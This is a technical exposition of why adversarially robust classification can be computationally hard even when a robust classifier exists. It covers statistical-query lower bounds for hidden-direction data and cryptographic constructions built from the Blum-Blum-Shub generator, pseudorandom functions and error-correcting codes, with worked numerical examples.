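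The small pair illustrates the gain from repetition. Its bumps would overlap heavily with δ = 1/m² = 1/4, so this example uses δ = 0.01. The bumps have a standard deviation of 0.1 and sit at ±0.995 for class 0 and at 0 and ±1.723 for class 1. The sets S_A and S_B contain everything within 0.2 of these centres, which covers about 95% of the readings and leaves a gap of 0.33. With k = 1,000, almost every sample has at least 900 readings in the right set. To overturn the vote, an adversary must move 400 readings by at least 0.164 each, which requires a perturbation of length about 3.3, whereas with one direction a perturbation of about 0.16 could be enough.

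### Why the number of matched moments must grow

In this small example the secret is easy to find. Leaving out the blur, the average of ⟨x, w⟩⁴ over class 0 for a unit vector w is

3 − 2·(⟨w, u₁⟩⁴ + ⋯ + ⟨w, u_k⟩⁴).

The fourth moment along w reaches its minimum of 1 exactly when w is one of the secret directions or its opposite. Trying random directions would not work in practice, because with d = 1,000 and one secret direction, the fourth moment along a random direction is typically within about 0.00001 of 3, the value for pure noise. Instead, a learner can use statistical queries to estimate the average of every product of four coordinates. There are about 42 billion such averages at d = 1,000, and their number grows only like d⁴. From this table of averages, the learner can compute the fourth moment in any direction, and standard methods for decomposing such tables recover u₁, …, u_k.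 The learner can then classify robustly by the vote.

The same attack works for any fixed m, using products of 2m coordinates. At m = 10 and d = 1,000, it would need about 5 × 10⁴¹ averages, which is impossible in practice. The task would still count as easy, because the number of averages grows like d^20, which is polynomial in d. Defeating the attack requires m to grow with d. Bubeck and colleagues set m to about d^γ, a small power of d, so that d^(2m) grows faster than any polynomial in d.

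As m grows, the radius √(k/m) stays large only if k grows too, but every secret direction gives the learner more evidence. The proof bounds this evidence using a factor m^O(k), which grows with k, and a factor d^(−Ω(m)), which shrinks with m. The second factor outweighs the first only if k is at most about m·log d/log m. This limits the radius to order √(log d/log m), which equals √(1/γ) when m = d^γ, so the classifier can tolerate any constant perturbation if γ is small enough. If m grows more slowly than any power of d, the radius can grow with the dimension, but the lower bound then covers only less precise queries. The 2019 version by Bubeck and colleagues states the radius as log^0.49 d. At d = 1,000,000, this is about 3.6 if the constant factor is 1, while the samples have length around 1,000.

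This is far from maximal robustness. The theorem is also asymptotic in d, and the construction does not produce a hard task at the dimension of a photograph. If all the unspecified constants were 1, a radius of 10 would require γ = 0.01, and m = d^0.01 would not reach 10 until d = 10^100.

### The giveaway coordinate

So far the task is hard even without an adversary, because an SQ learner cannot efficiently find any classifier that does noticeably better than guessing. To obtain a separation, Bubeck and colleagues add one coordinate at the front of each sample. Its value is 0 for class 0 and ρ for class 1, where ρ > 0 can be as small as one likes:

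class 0: (0, y) with y from D0; class 1: (ρ, y) with y from D1.

The rule "answer 1 if the first coordinate exceeds ρ/2" is linear and makes no ordinary errors. It is the same for every pair in the family, so a learner that knows the family needs no data to find it. General-purpose methods such as logistic regression can also learn a linear rule for these data in polynomial time.

An adversary can erase this signal with a small perturbation of size ρ by setting the first coordinate of every class 1 sample to 0. Only the hidden directions then distinguish the classes. Changes of ρ/2 are enough, since the adversary can move the first coordinate of both classes to ρ/2, but the theorem states the result for radii above ρ.

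This makes robust learning as hard as the original task. If an efficient SQ learner could find a classifier f that is robust at some radius above ρ, we could use it to solve the original task. We would attach a 0 to every sample from D0 and a ρ to every sample from D1, run the learner, and classify each new y by f(0, y). If y comes from D0, the point (0, y) is an unaltered sample. If y comes from D1, (0, y) lies at distance ρ from the sample (ρ, y), so f still classifies it correctly if it is robust at that sample. The ordinary error of this rule is therefore no larger than the robust loss of f. Since no efficient SQ learner can solve the original task, none can find such an f.

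The vote ignores the extra coordinate, so its radius remains of order √(k/m). A classifier that tolerates large changes therefore exists, but no efficient SQ learner can guarantee tolerance even to changes barely larger than ρ. The device works for any task that is hard to learn and has a robust classifier, and Bubeck and colleagues used it again in 2019 for a task built from a pseudorandom generator. This generality also makes the device look contrived, since the added signal is unrelated to the rest of the data.

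### Small changes to every coordinate

The construction above measures perturbations by their Euclidean length. For the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the change in each coordinate separately, Bubeck and colleagues replace every sample x by Hx, where H is a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix with entries +1 and −1 and perpendicular columns. In two dimensions, H maps (a, b) to (a + b, a − b).

For d-dimensional inputs, H multiplies every Euclidean length by √d. A perturbation that changes each coordinate of Hx by at most ε has Euclidean length at most ε√d. The classifier can undo the transform, which leaves a perturbation of x of length at most ε, and then apply the vote. It therefore tolerates ℓ∞ changes of the same order, √(k/m). The learner knows H and can invert it, so the transform hides nothing from the learner.

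The transform spreads the giveaway coordinate over the whole input. If the first column of H consists of ones, every coordinate of a class 1 sample shifts by ρ, and the average of all coordinates equals the old first coordinate. In an image, this shift would slightly change the overall brightness. An adversary can erase the signal by shifting every coordinate back by ρ, so robust learning remains hard for every ε above ρ.

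The coordinates of Hx are much larger than those of x, with a typical size of √d and a largest value of order √(d log d). At d = 1,024, a typical coordinate is about 32 and the largest about 120, so a constant ℓ∞ radius is again small compared with the data.

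## The statistical-query lower bound, step by step

To prove that no efficient SQ learner can classify the hidden-direction data, Bubeck and colleagues compare both classes with Gaussian noise. For almost every choice of the secret subspace, any given query has nearly the same average over either class as over the noise. The oracle can therefore answer each query with the Gaussian average, which contains no information about the subspace.

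### The oracle

In the version that Bubeck and colleagues use, the oracle answers a query h, with values between 0 and 1, by returning two numbers u and v with

|u − E_D0[h]| ≤ τ and |v − E_D1[h]| ≤ τ,

where E_D0 and E_D1 are the averages over the two classes. The learner can choose each query in the light of earlier answers and can compute for as long as it likes in between. Each query takes at least one step, so a lower bound on the number of queries is also a lower bound on running time. The oracle may return any numbers within the tolerance, including the least helpful ones.

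A learner with real data can simulate the oracle by averaging h over samples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n independent values between 0 and 1 misses the true mean by more than τ with probability at most 2e^(−2nτ²). T queries involve 2T averages, so it is enough to draw

n = ln(4T/η) / (2τ²)

fresh samples from each class for every query. All the answers are then within τ with probability at least 1 − η. The total is the earlier estimate of T/τ² times a logarithmic factor, in line with the general simulation that Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, describes. For 1,000 queries with τ = 0.01 and η = 0.01, this factor raises the total from ten million to 64.5 million samples from each class, or about 64,500 per query. If the learner fixes all its queries in advance, one batch of 64,500 per class can serve for all of them. Precision is expensive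 in samples: answers ten times as precise take a hundred times as many.

Many other standard algorithms also need only such averages. *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques* (Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2012) lists expectation maximisation, local search, simulated annealing, k-means clustering, principal component analysis, naive Bayes, neural networks, and first- and second-order methods for convex optimisation. Gradient descent fits because the gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients on single examples. Each coordinate of the gradient, after rescaling, is one query, so 100,000 steps on a network with a million weights take 10¹¹ queries. Some methods need adapting first. The perceptron, an early algorithm that updates a linear classifier one example at a time, did not seem to fit the model until researchers found an SQ version.

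### The correlation between two planted distributions

Let G be the Gaussian density, in one dimension or in d, and let P_U be the density of one class when the secret subspace is U. The relative excess R_U(x) = P_U(x)/G(x) − 1 is positive where the class is denser than noise and negative where it is thinner. Its average over Gaussian noise is 0, and for any query h,

E_(P_U)[h] − E_G[h] = E_G[h · R_U].

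The pairwise correlation of two planted distributions relative to the Gaussian is

χ(U, U′) = ∫ P_U(x) P_U′(x) / G(x) dx − 1 = E_G[R_U · R_U′].

The pairwise correlation between two distributions is large when both differ from the noise in the same places. If it is close to 0, a query that detects one of them reveals little about the other.

With a single hidden direction, the correlation has an exact formula. In their 2016 work, Diakonikolas and colleagues write the ratio A(t)/G(t) as 1 plus a sum of terms a_j · He_j(t)/√(j!). The coefficient a_j is the average of He_j(t)/√(j!) over A. If A matches the first m Gaussian moments, a₁, …, a_m are all 0. Projecting the planted distribution onto another direction at angle θ multiplies the j-th coefficient by (cos θ)^j. Consequently,

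χ(v, v′) = Σ a_j² (cos θ)^j, summed over j > m.

The correlation between the distributions for two directions at angle θ is at most |cos θ|^(m+1) times the correlation of one distribution with itself. In the small pair from the previous section, class 0 has bumps of standard deviation 0.1 at ±0.995 and matches three moments, so m = 3. Its correlation with itself is about 4.8. For two directions with cos θ = 0.03, the leading term of the correlation is 0.16 × 0.03⁴, so the correlation is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷.

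Bubeck and colleagues needed a different argument for k directions, one that is cruder but works for large k. Let r(t) = A(t)/G(t) − 1. The ratio P_U(x)/G(x) is then the product of k factors 1 + r(⟨x, u_i⟩). If the two subspaces are the same, the k coordinates are independent and the correlation is (1 + χ(A))^k − 1, where χ(A) is the correlation of A with itself. This is at most m^O(k), and for the small pair with k = 10 it is already about 45 million.

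Now suppose that U and V are different subspaces from the family, with secret directions u₁, …, u_k and v₁, …, v_k.

1. Multiplying out the 2k factors gives one term for each choice of a set S of directions in U and a set T of directions in V. If exactly one of the two sets is empty, independence makes the term's average 0. If both are empty, the term is 1, which cancels the −1 in the definition. What remains are averages of products of r(⟨x, u_i⟩) over S and r(⟨x, v_i⟩) over T. Assume that S is at least as large as T, since the other case is symmetric.
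2. Each v_i is the sum of a short vector in U, of length at most d^(−0.49), and a vector ṽ_i perpendicular to U. A Taylor expansion of r(⟨x, v_i⟩) around ⟨x, ṽ_i⟩ gives terms of order 0 to m in the short part, plus a remainder of order m + 1.
3. Take a product that contains no remainders. After expanding it into monomials in the coordinates along U, each monomial has total degree at most m|T|, which is at most m|S|. Some direction u_j with j in S therefore appears to a power l ≤ m. This coordinate is independent of everything else in the monomial, so the average contains the factor E_G[r(t)·t^l]. That factor is the difference between the l-th moments of A and of the Gaussian, which is 0.
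4. Every surviving product therefore contains at least one remainder, and with it at least m + 1 factors of size d^(−0.49). Other factors partly offset this smallness. The blur keeps the l-th derivative of r below m^O(l+1), so if m and k are small enough powers of d, each order of the expansion still gains a factor d^(−Ω(1)). There are m^O(k) products in all.

The result is

χ(U, V) ≤ m^O(k) · d^(−Ω(m)) for U ≠ V.

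The same bound holds for the class built from B.

### How many subspaces one query can expose

A query h exposes a subspace U if its average over a class planted in U differs from its Gaussian average by more than τ. The Gaussian average is an invalid answer only when h exposes U. Let β bound the correlation of a planted distribution with itself, and let κ bound the correlation between distributions planted in two different subspaces.

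Suppose that for N subspaces the average over class 0 is too high by more than τ. Adding up these N excesses and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(Nτ)² < (E_G[h · ΣR_U])² ≤ E_G[h²] · E_G[(ΣR_U)²] ≤ Nβ + N²κ.

The last step uses h ≤ 1 and the fact that there are N pairs of a subspace with itself and fewer than N² pairs of different subspaces. If τ² > κ, then N < β/(τ² − κ). The same bound holds for averages that are too low, and both bounds also hold for class 1, so one query exposes at most 4β/(τ² − κ) subspaces.

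For the small pair with one direction in d = 1,000,000 dimensions, there are more than 10⁹⁷ directions whose pairwise inner products are all at most 0.03. At precision 0.001, one query exposes fewer than 20 million of them, so even this easy task would take more than 10⁸⁹ queries. The guarantee no longer applies once τ² falls below κ, which for these directions happens at a precision of about 0.0004. This is consistent with the fourth-moment attack, which needs very precise answers because the secret direction changes each average by only about 1/d², or 10⁻¹² here.

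The lower bound follows by running the learner with an oracle that always returns Gaussian averages. Fix any random choices in the learner in advance. Its queries may depend on earlier answers, but these answers are the same for every subspace, so the learner asks the same T queries and outputs the same classifier f each time. Unless T is at least about

|family| · (τ² − κ) / β,

the queries leave nearly all subspaces unexposed, and for those subspaces every answer was legal.

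The classifier f is a function with values 0 and 1, so the same count applies to it. For nearly all subspaces, the fractions of the two classes on which f outputs 1 differ by at most 2τ. Its error rates on the two classes then add up to at least 1 − 2τ, so f is at best barely better than a coin flip. The earlier reduction for the giveaway coordinate also works for queries, because a query h about the extended samples can be answered with two queries about the original samples, one for h(0, y) on D0 and one for h(ρ, y) on D1.

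Bubeck and colleagues take the counting step from Feldman and colleagues, whose framework extends an older one for Boolean functions. In the older framework, the SQ dimension of a class is the largest number D of its functions whose pairwise correlations are at most 1/D. Reyzin presents the theorem of Blum and colleagues (1994) that learning a class of SQ dimension D at precision τ takes at least (Dτ² − 1)/2 queries. Reyzin also includes a short proof by Szörényi, which uses the Cauchy–Schwarz step above to get a slightly weaker bound. Parity functions on 100 bits are uncorrelated, so D = 2¹⁰⁰, and learning them at precision 0.001 takes at least about 6 × 10²³ queries.

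For Boolean functions, a similar lower bound holds when the oracle's errors come from random sampling rather than from an adversary. Reyzin also describes an "honest" oracle, which returns the average of the query over freshly drawn samples, and a learner that uses it still needs a total number of samples at least proportional to D. Feldman and colleagues define a stronger oracle than the ordinary one. It estimates a probability p to within the larger of 1/t and √(p(1 − p)/t), which is about the accuracy that t samples provide. For p = 0.0001 and a million samples, the error is at most 0.00001, whereas the ordinary oracle with τ = 1/√t could be off by 0.001. This stronger oracle and the ordinary one are equivalent up to polynomial factors, so the choice between them does not affect whether a task counts as hard.

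Exponentially many queries are also enough to solve the task by brute force. For each candidate subspace in the family, the learner asks how often that subspace's vote outputs 1 on each class. The two answers are close to 0 and 1 for the true subspace and nearly equal for a wrong one, so a precision of 1/4 is enough to tell these cases apart.

### Setting the parameters

The count is useful only if κ is smaller than τ² and the family is much larger than β/τ². This is the reason for the limit on k from the previous section, a small constant times m·log d/log m. Below that limit, κ is small enough for the precision to be as fine as m^(−Θ(k)). With m = d^Θ(γ), this gives the theorem: for every small enough γ > 0 and every giveaway size ρ, there is a family of tasks in which

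- an efficiently computable classifier has robustness radius of order √(1/γ) and fails on a fraction 2^(−d^Ω(γ)) of samples;
- an SQ learner needs at least 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries to find a classifier that withstands changes of any size above ρ on 99% of samples, even if every answer has precision 2^(−d^Ω(γ)).

The second part covers learners that receive much more precise answers than real data could provide. Simulating a single answer of this precision would take 2^(d^Ω(γ)) samples, more than any polynomial in d. The theorem therefore also covers learners that estimate averages from polynomially many samples.

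With k at its limit, a smaller m increases the radius, but the lower bound then covers only coarser precisions, down to about d^(−Ω(m)). In the table, α is a small positive constant. Bubeck and colleagues give the first two settings, and the others follow from the same formulas.

| Matched moments m | Robustness radius, up to a constant | Finest precision covered |
|---|---|---|
| d^γ | √(1/γ) | 2^(−d^Ω(γ)) |
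| 2^((log d)^(2α)) | (log d)^(1/2 − α) | 2^(−2^((log d)^Ω(α))) |
| log d | √(log d / log log d) | d^(−Ω(log d)) |
| a large constant | √(log d) | d^(−Ω(1)) |

In the first three rows, simulating one query answer takes more than polynomially many samples, so the task is still hard for efficient SQ learners. In the last row, polynomially many samples can estimate an answer more accurately than the required precision, so the bound no longer rules out an efficient learner. The method therefore shows hardness for radii approaching √(log d), but not at √(log d) itself.

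With all constants set to 1 and d = 1,000,000, a radius of 2 corresponds to m ≈ 32 and a precision of about 10⁻¹⁹⁰. At a radius of 3, m is about 5 and the precision is about 10⁻²⁸. At a radius of 4, which is still only 0.4% of the length of a typical sample, the precision is about 10⁻¹⁴. The true constants are unknown, so these figures only show how quickly the guarantee weakens as the radius grows.

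### Later bounds for hidden directions

The 2016 bound covered only one hidden direction, and it required the planted distribution A to match m moments exactly and to have a finite correlation with itself. Later work allowed approximate matching and replaced the single direction with a low-dimensional subspace. In 2024, Diakonikolas and colleagues removed the remaining condition, finite self-correlation, which fails for isolated points, so SQ hardness does not require the blur.

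The Cauchy–Schwarz count fails without a finite β, so the 2024 proof analyzes the query function directly. Any function with values between −1 and 1 has an expansion in Hermite polynomials of d variables, and the squares of its coefficients sum to at most 1. Planting a distribution in a subspace changes the function's average only through the part of these coefficients in that subspace. Terms of degree 1 to m contribute nothing if the moments match. For higher degrees, a random subspace captures only a tiny part of the coefficients because there are so many other directions. The proof first cuts off the far tails of A to keep its higher moments finite, and it bounds the very high degrees separately. Each query therefore detects at most a fraction 2^(−d^Ω(1)) of all subspaces, at a precision of roughly d^(−m/4) when m and the dimension of the subspace are small. The 1/4 in the exponent cannot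 be improved in general, since a single query with precision d^(−(m+2)/4) solves one particular instance.

The older theorem is still useful where exact exponents matter. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) relies on it because the newer bound appears to be quantitatively weaker for such problems and better suited to separating polynomial from super-polynomial algorithms, which is the distinction that matters for robust classification.

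Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, extend the hardness of detecting a single hidden direction to polynomial threshold tests. Such a test computes a polynomial of all the samples together and compares it with a threshold. Unlike an SQ algorithm, it can combine coordinates of different samples directly. They prove that if A matches m moments, no such test reliably distinguishes the planted data from noise with fewer than about d^(m/4) samples, unless the polynomial's degree is at least a power of d. The result needs no condition on A beyond moment matching, although m must be even and at most a small power of d.

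The corresponding limit for efficient SQ algorithms is about d^(m/2) samples. At d = 1,000 and m = 20, that is 10³⁰ samples, compared with 10¹⁵ for threshold tests. The difference is real, since for some choices of A with a constant number of matched moments, a threshold test of degree about log d succeeds with roughly d^(m/4) samples, too few for an efficient SQ algorithm. An SQ bound can therefore overstate how many samples other methods need. In the robust classification task, however, m grows with d, so both limits are super-polynomial.

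Statisticians still use the hidden-direction method. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) applies a version in which an SQ algorithm needs either 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries or one query of accuracy d^(−m/16). *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) uses the method for regression, and *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) for confidence sets. All three papers concern corrupted training data, so they do not directly address adversarial examples.

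### The largest radius compatible with hardness

Bubeck and colleagues left open whether a task can be hard when its robust classifier has a radius larger than about √(log d) and the data have length about √d. They asked how fast the radius Ψ(d) of the existing robust classifier must grow before a polynomial-time learner can always find a classifier that withstands changes of length 1 on two-thirds of samples. If √(log d) were the true limit, a task could be hard only if its best classifiers tolerated no more than small changes.

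Later in 2018, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues showed, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that the limit is much higher. They constructed a hard task that has a maximally robust classifier.

For the hidden-direction task in the SQ model, the 2024 theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues also appears to allow a larger radius. The original limit on k comes from the self-correlation m^O(k), which grows exponentially in k. The newer theorem replaces it with a factor of at most about (k + m)^(m/2), which grows only polynomially in k for fixed m. With k = d^0.2 and m = d^0.02, this factor is roughly d^(0.1m), while the factor that makes learning hard is close to d^(−0.2m). Queries of precision d^(−Ω(m)) would still fail, and the vote would have a radius of order √(k/m) = d^0.09. Other choices of k and m bring the radius exponent close to 1/6.

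This is a calculation from the theorem's formula, and neither paper states it. If it is correct, the √(log d) limit came from the proof method, not the task. The gain would appear only in very high dimensions, since even at d = 1,000,000, d^0.09 is about 3.5, still less than √(log d), which is about 3.7.

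## Tasks built from pseudorandom generators, pseudorandom functions and error-correcting codes

The lower bound for hidden directions covers only SQ learners, and the robust classifiers in that task tolerate only changes that are small compared with the data. In November 2018, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues proposed a task meant to remove both limits. One class consists of random bit strings, and the other of strings from a pseudorandom generator with a trapdoor. This task is hard for every efficient learner if an unproven assumption about arithmetic modulo the product of two primes holds.

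### A generator that takes square roots

The generator comes from a 1986 paper by Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub. It uses two large primes p and q that each leave remainder 3 on division by 4, and their product N = pq. A number is a square modulo N if it is the remainder of some x² on division by N. A typical square has four square roots modulo N, and the condition on p and q ensures that exactly one of them is itself a square. The generator starts from a square x₀ and repeatedly takes the root that is a square, producing x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. For each x_i, it outputs 1 if x_i is odd and 0 if x_i is even.

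With p = 7 and q = 11, N is 77. Let x₀ = 9. The four square roots of 9 modulo 77 are 3, 25, 52 and 74, and only 25 is itself a square modulo 77, since 25 = 5². The special root of 25 is 16, that of 16 is 4, and that of 4 is 9 again. The output is therefore 1, 0, 0, 1, after which it repeats. With primes of hundreds of digits, the sequence is ordinarily too long for anyone to see it repeat.

Anyone who knows p and q can find the special root of x quickly. It equals x^((p+1)/4) modulo p and x^((q+1)/4) modulo q, and these two remainders determine it modulo N. For x = 9, the remainders are 9² ≡ 4 modulo 7 and 9³ ≡ 3 modulo 11, and 25 is the only number below 77 with both. Without the factors, squaring, which runs the sequence in the opposite direction, is still easy, but finding square roots modulo N is as hard as factoring N.

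In the task of Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, a class 1 sample is a random seed of about n bits, which determines x₀, followed by the generator's output. The number N also has about n bits, and the whole string has length n^c for some constant c > 1. A class 0 sample is a random string of the same length. The family contains one such task for each choice of p and q.

### Why the strings look random

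The hardness claim rests on the quadratic residuosity assumption. The Jacobi symbol, which can be computed quickly without knowing the factors of N, rules out about half of all numbers as squares modulo N. Half of the remaining numbers are squares. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell these squares from the remaining non-squares noticeably better than by guessing.

If a program could predict the generator's next bit, we could use it to decide whether a number z that passes the quick test is a square. We give the program z², and it predicts whether the special root of z² is odd or even. That root is either z or N − z, since both pass the quick test and exactly one of them is a square. Because N is odd, one of the two is odd and the other is even, so the predicted parity identifies the square. For N = 77, both 25 and 52 pass the quick test, and both have the square 9. If the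 program predicts "odd", then 25 is the square.

The program might need x₀ and all the earlier bits to make a prediction. We can supply these by squaring z² repeatedly, which produces the earlier numbers in the sequence. The program also needs to be right only slightly more than half the time, since we can run it on many randomised versions of z and combine the answers. By a standard argument, any program that distinguishes the whole output string from random bits can be used to predict some bit from the ones before it, so the result extends to such programs.

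Training examples do not help the learner either. Degwekar and colleagues describe a version of the generator that runs in the easy direction, repeatedly squaring a random number modulo N, recording one bit at each step, and printing the last number in full. A learner that knows N could therefore generate as many examples of class 1 as it needs, and examples of class 0 are just random bits.

Bubeck, Lee and colleagues conclude that any polynomial-time learner has accuracy close to chance on some task in the family. Adding a giveaway coordinate, as in the hidden-direction task, makes ordinary learning easy but leaves robust learning hard. A learner with unlimited computing time needs O(n) examples, because N takes about n bits to write down and the finite-list theorem applies.

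### The gap in the trapdoor argument

A separation also requires that some robust classifier for the task run efficiently. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues gave separate arguments for robustness and efficiency.

Robustness follows from counting strings. Suppose the seed has 1,000 bits and the whole string has 10,000. For a given N, class 1 contains at most 2^1000 strings. At most 2^8813 strings are within 3,000 flips of any one of them, so at most 2^9813 strings are that close to class 1. This is a fraction 2^(−187) of all strings, so a random string is almost never that close. The rule "answer 1 if the input is within 1,500 flips of some string in class 1, and 0 otherwise" therefore tolerates 1,500 flips on nearly every sample. Flipping r bits moves a string a Euclidean distance of √r, so for strings of length d, flipping a constant fraction of the bits moves them a distance of order √d, comparable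 to the diameter of the data. But evaluating this rule by brute force means searching through 2^1000 strings.

The argument for efficiency uses the trapdoor. Someone who knows p and q reads the seed, regenerates the other 9,000 bits and compares them with the input. Samples of class 1 always match, and a random string matches with probability 2^(−9000). This test is fast, but it needs an intact seed. In the small example, if the seed is x₀ = 9, or 0001001 in binary, flipping one bit can give 0011001, which is 25. Starting from 25, the generator outputs 0, 0, 1, 1, which agrees with the original output 1, 0, 0, 1 in only two of four places, the same as a random string would on average.

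Degwekar and colleagues pointed out that these two arguments do not give a single classifier that is both efficient and maximally robust. The trapdoor test still works after a constant number of flips, because the classifier can try undoing every possible pattern of that many flips and run the test on each result. For strings of length n and c flips, this takes about n^c tests, which is polynomial only if c stays fixed as n grows.

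A better search would look for flips only in the seed, since the classifier can tolerate a minority of disagreements in the remaining bits, but it would still be too slow. A 1,000-bit seed has about 170 million patterns of three flips, but about 10^85 patterns of 50 flips. Flipping 50 bits changes only 0.5% of the 10,000-bit string.

No one has shown that an efficient robust classifier is impossible here. Degwekar and colleagues leave three questions open, all of them assuming that the classifier knows the factors of N:

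- Is there an efficient classifier that tolerates a number of flips that grows with n?
- Is there one that withstands random noise, where each bit flips with probability 1/√n?
- If the adversary deletes the one number that the string contains in full, and changes nothing else, can the factors still help to tell the remaining bits from random ones?

They call the last question a long-standing problem in computational number theory that cryptanalysts have also considered, and the first a harder variant of it.

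The version that Bubeck and colleagues published at ICML 2019 includes this task as a second hardness result. Its introduction still states that the construction guarantees a classifier with a radius of order √d, and the list of properties still describes that classifier as efficiently computable. Only a remark at the end of the section notes that this property is unclear because an adversary can corrupt the seed.

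The remark also describes a fix proposed by Degwekar and colleagues, which is to encode every string with an error-correcting code. The classifier decodes the input to recover the original string, including the seed, and then runs the trapdoor test. Encoding does not make the classes easier to tell apart, because anyone could apply the public code to the original strings. With this change, the task has an efficient classifier that tolerates a constant fraction of flipped bits, still under the quadratic residuosity assumption.

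### Encoding a pseudorandom function

With error-correcting codes in place, the trapdoor is no longer necessary. Degwekar and colleagues build a similar task from any pseudorandom function F_k, which exists if one-way functions do. They start from a learning problem by Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant, in which x is a random string and k is the secret key:

class 0: (x, F_k(x)); class 1: (x, 1 − F_k(x)).

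Telling the classes apart means predicting F_k(x), which no efficient learner can do. But this task has no robust classifier, efficient or otherwise, because flipping the last bit turns a sample of one class into a sample of the other. Encoding the pair moves the two samples far apart. Adding the class bit at the front then makes ordinary learning easy:

class 0: (0, Encode(x, F_k(x))); class 1: (1, Encode(x, 1 − F_k(x))).

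Building F_k from a one-way function takes two steps. The one-way function gives a pseudorandom generator G that doubles the length of its seed, and a construction by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1986) then turns G into F_k. Let G₀(s) and G₁(s) be the left and right halves of G(s). Evaluating F_k at x = 101 means applying G₁ to the key k, then G₀, then G₁, and outputting the first bit of the result. The tree of possible inputs has exponentially many leaves, but evaluating F_k at one of them takes only one call to G per bit of x.

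For the encoding, Degwekar and colleagues use a code by Guruswami and Indyk (2001) that turns n bits into m = O(n/γ³) bits and corrects up to (1/4 − γ)m flips in polynomial time, for any constant γ > 0. They choose γ = 1/8, so the code corrects m/8 flips and m is proportional to n. A smaller γ brings the tolerance closer to a quarter but makes the strings longer. They also sketch, without a formal proof, how to approach a tolerance of one half. The decoder would return a short list of candidate messages, and F_k would output n bits instead of one so that someone with the key could recognise the right candidate.

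The resulting task has the three properties of a separation.

**It is easy to learn without robustness.** The first bit is the class, so the classifier that outputs it makes no errors.

**It has an efficient robust classifier.** Someone who knows k can ignore the first bit, decode the rest to obtain a pair (x, c), and answer 0 if c = F_k(x) and 1 otherwise. If an adversary flips at most m/8 bits, the decoder recovers the original pair, so this classifier is correct throughout the ball around every sample. If it first rounds every coordinate to 0 or 1, it also tolerates Euclidean perturbations of real-valued inputs. Changing a bit then requires moving its coordinate by at least 1/2, so a perturbation of length L changes at most 4L² bits. For m = 10,000, the classifier withstands 1,250 flips, or a perturbation of length up to about 17.7, while the diameter of the data is at most about 100.

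**The task is hard to learn robustly.** The adversary sets the first bit of every sample to 0. Suppose an efficient learner outputs a classifier R that labels these altered samples correctly with probability 1/2 + α. The following procedure would then distinguish F_k, for a random key k, from a truly random function. Let O be the unknown function.

1. Pick random strings x, look up O(x), and turn each pair into a training example, either (0, Encode(x, O(x))) or (1, Encode(x, 1 − O(x))).
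2. Run the learner on these examples to obtain R.
3. Pick a new random string x* and a random bit c, and apply R to (0, Encode(x*, c)). If R answers 0, guess that O(x*) = c. If R answers 1, guess that O(x*) = 1 − c.
4. Look up O(x*) and check the guess.

If O is F_k, the input in step 3 is an altered sample from a random class, and the guess is right exactly when R is right, which has probability 1/2 + α. If O is a random function, the examples contain no information about O(x*) unless x* is among them, so the guess is right half the time. With a million examples and x of length 127, the chance of such a repeat is about 6 × 10^(−33). The probability of a correct guess therefore differs between the two cases by almost exactly α. No efficient procedure can noticeably distinguish F_k from a random function, so α must be negligible.

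This meets the stronger definition of hardness that Degwekar and colleagues use, because the same simple adversary defeats every efficient learner. The adversary needs only one flip, while the robust classifier tolerates m/8 flips.

The only difficulty for robust ERM is the number of keys. Data is not in short supply, by the finite-list theorem, and robust ERM can score a single key quickly because a key that decodes and classifies an example correctly is also correct throughout the ball around it.

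### A toy case with five copies of each bit

A small version of the task uses the code that repeats every bit five times. Let x have two bits, and let F_k take the values 0, 1, 1 and 0 at 00, 01, 10 and 11. Since F_k(10) = 1, the class 1 sample for x = 10 encodes the message 100, and its first bit is 1. The table shows this sample before and after two attacks.

| | First bit | Encoded part | Decoded pair (x, c) | Answer from first bit | Answer using k |
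|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1 | 11111 00000 00000 | (10, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Two flips | 0 | 11111 00000 01000 | (10, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Three flips | 1 | 11111 00000 01101 | (10, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The two-flip attack changes the first bit and one encoded bit. The rule that reads the first bit fails. The classifier with the key takes a majority vote in each block, recovers (10, 0), and computes that F_k(10) is not 0. Three flips in the last block overturn the vote, so the classifier with the key gives the wrong answer.

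No other classifier could do better at a radius of three. For x = 10, the class 0 sample is 0 11111 00000 11111, which differs from the class 1 sample in six places. Some string is therefore three flips away from both, and whichever label a classifier gives it is wrong for one of the two samples. The same is true for every x, so the robust losses on the two classes add up to at least 1 at this radius.

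With only four possible values of x, a learner could memorise F_k from a few examples. The task becomes hard when x is so long that new inputs almost never match earlier examples. But as x gets longer, repetition protects a smaller share of the string. A 100-bit message gives a 501-bit sample, and the code still guarantees correction of only two flips, or 0.4% of the bits. The code of Guruswami and Indyk avoids this problem.

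### Random examples and chosen inputs

The proof above works even for a weak pseudorandom function, which has to look random only to someone who sees its values at random inputs. Degwekar and colleagues adopt the standard definition, which requires security against an attacker who can choose the inputs. But their definition of a hard task gives the learner only random samples, and the proof uses O only at random inputs.

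The difference can be large for a particular function. Suppose we take a secure F_k with a 128-bit key and replace its values at 128 fixed inputs with the bits of the key. An attacker who can choose inputs can recover the key with 128 queries. A learner that sees a million random examples will almost certainly see none of these inputs, so the classification task remains hard.

Requiring only a weak pseudorandom function does not weaken the assumption needed for a hard task to exist, though, because any weak pseudorandom function yields a one-way function, which in turn yields a fully secure pseudorandom function. Full security gives a stronger result, because robust learning then stays hard even if the learner may choose strings x and ask for the corresponding samples.

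The examples also do not enable a learner to produce new samples of a chosen class. The learner can pick x and a bit c and encode them, but without F_k(x) it does not know which class the result belongs to. With the trapdoor generator, by contrast, anyone who knows N can produce new samples. Degwekar and colleagues note that the task therefore does not lead to public-key encryption, in which anyone must be able to encrypt. They also acknowledge that its hardness comes from the difficulty of learning F_k and not from the perturbations, which only remove the bit that had made the problem easy.

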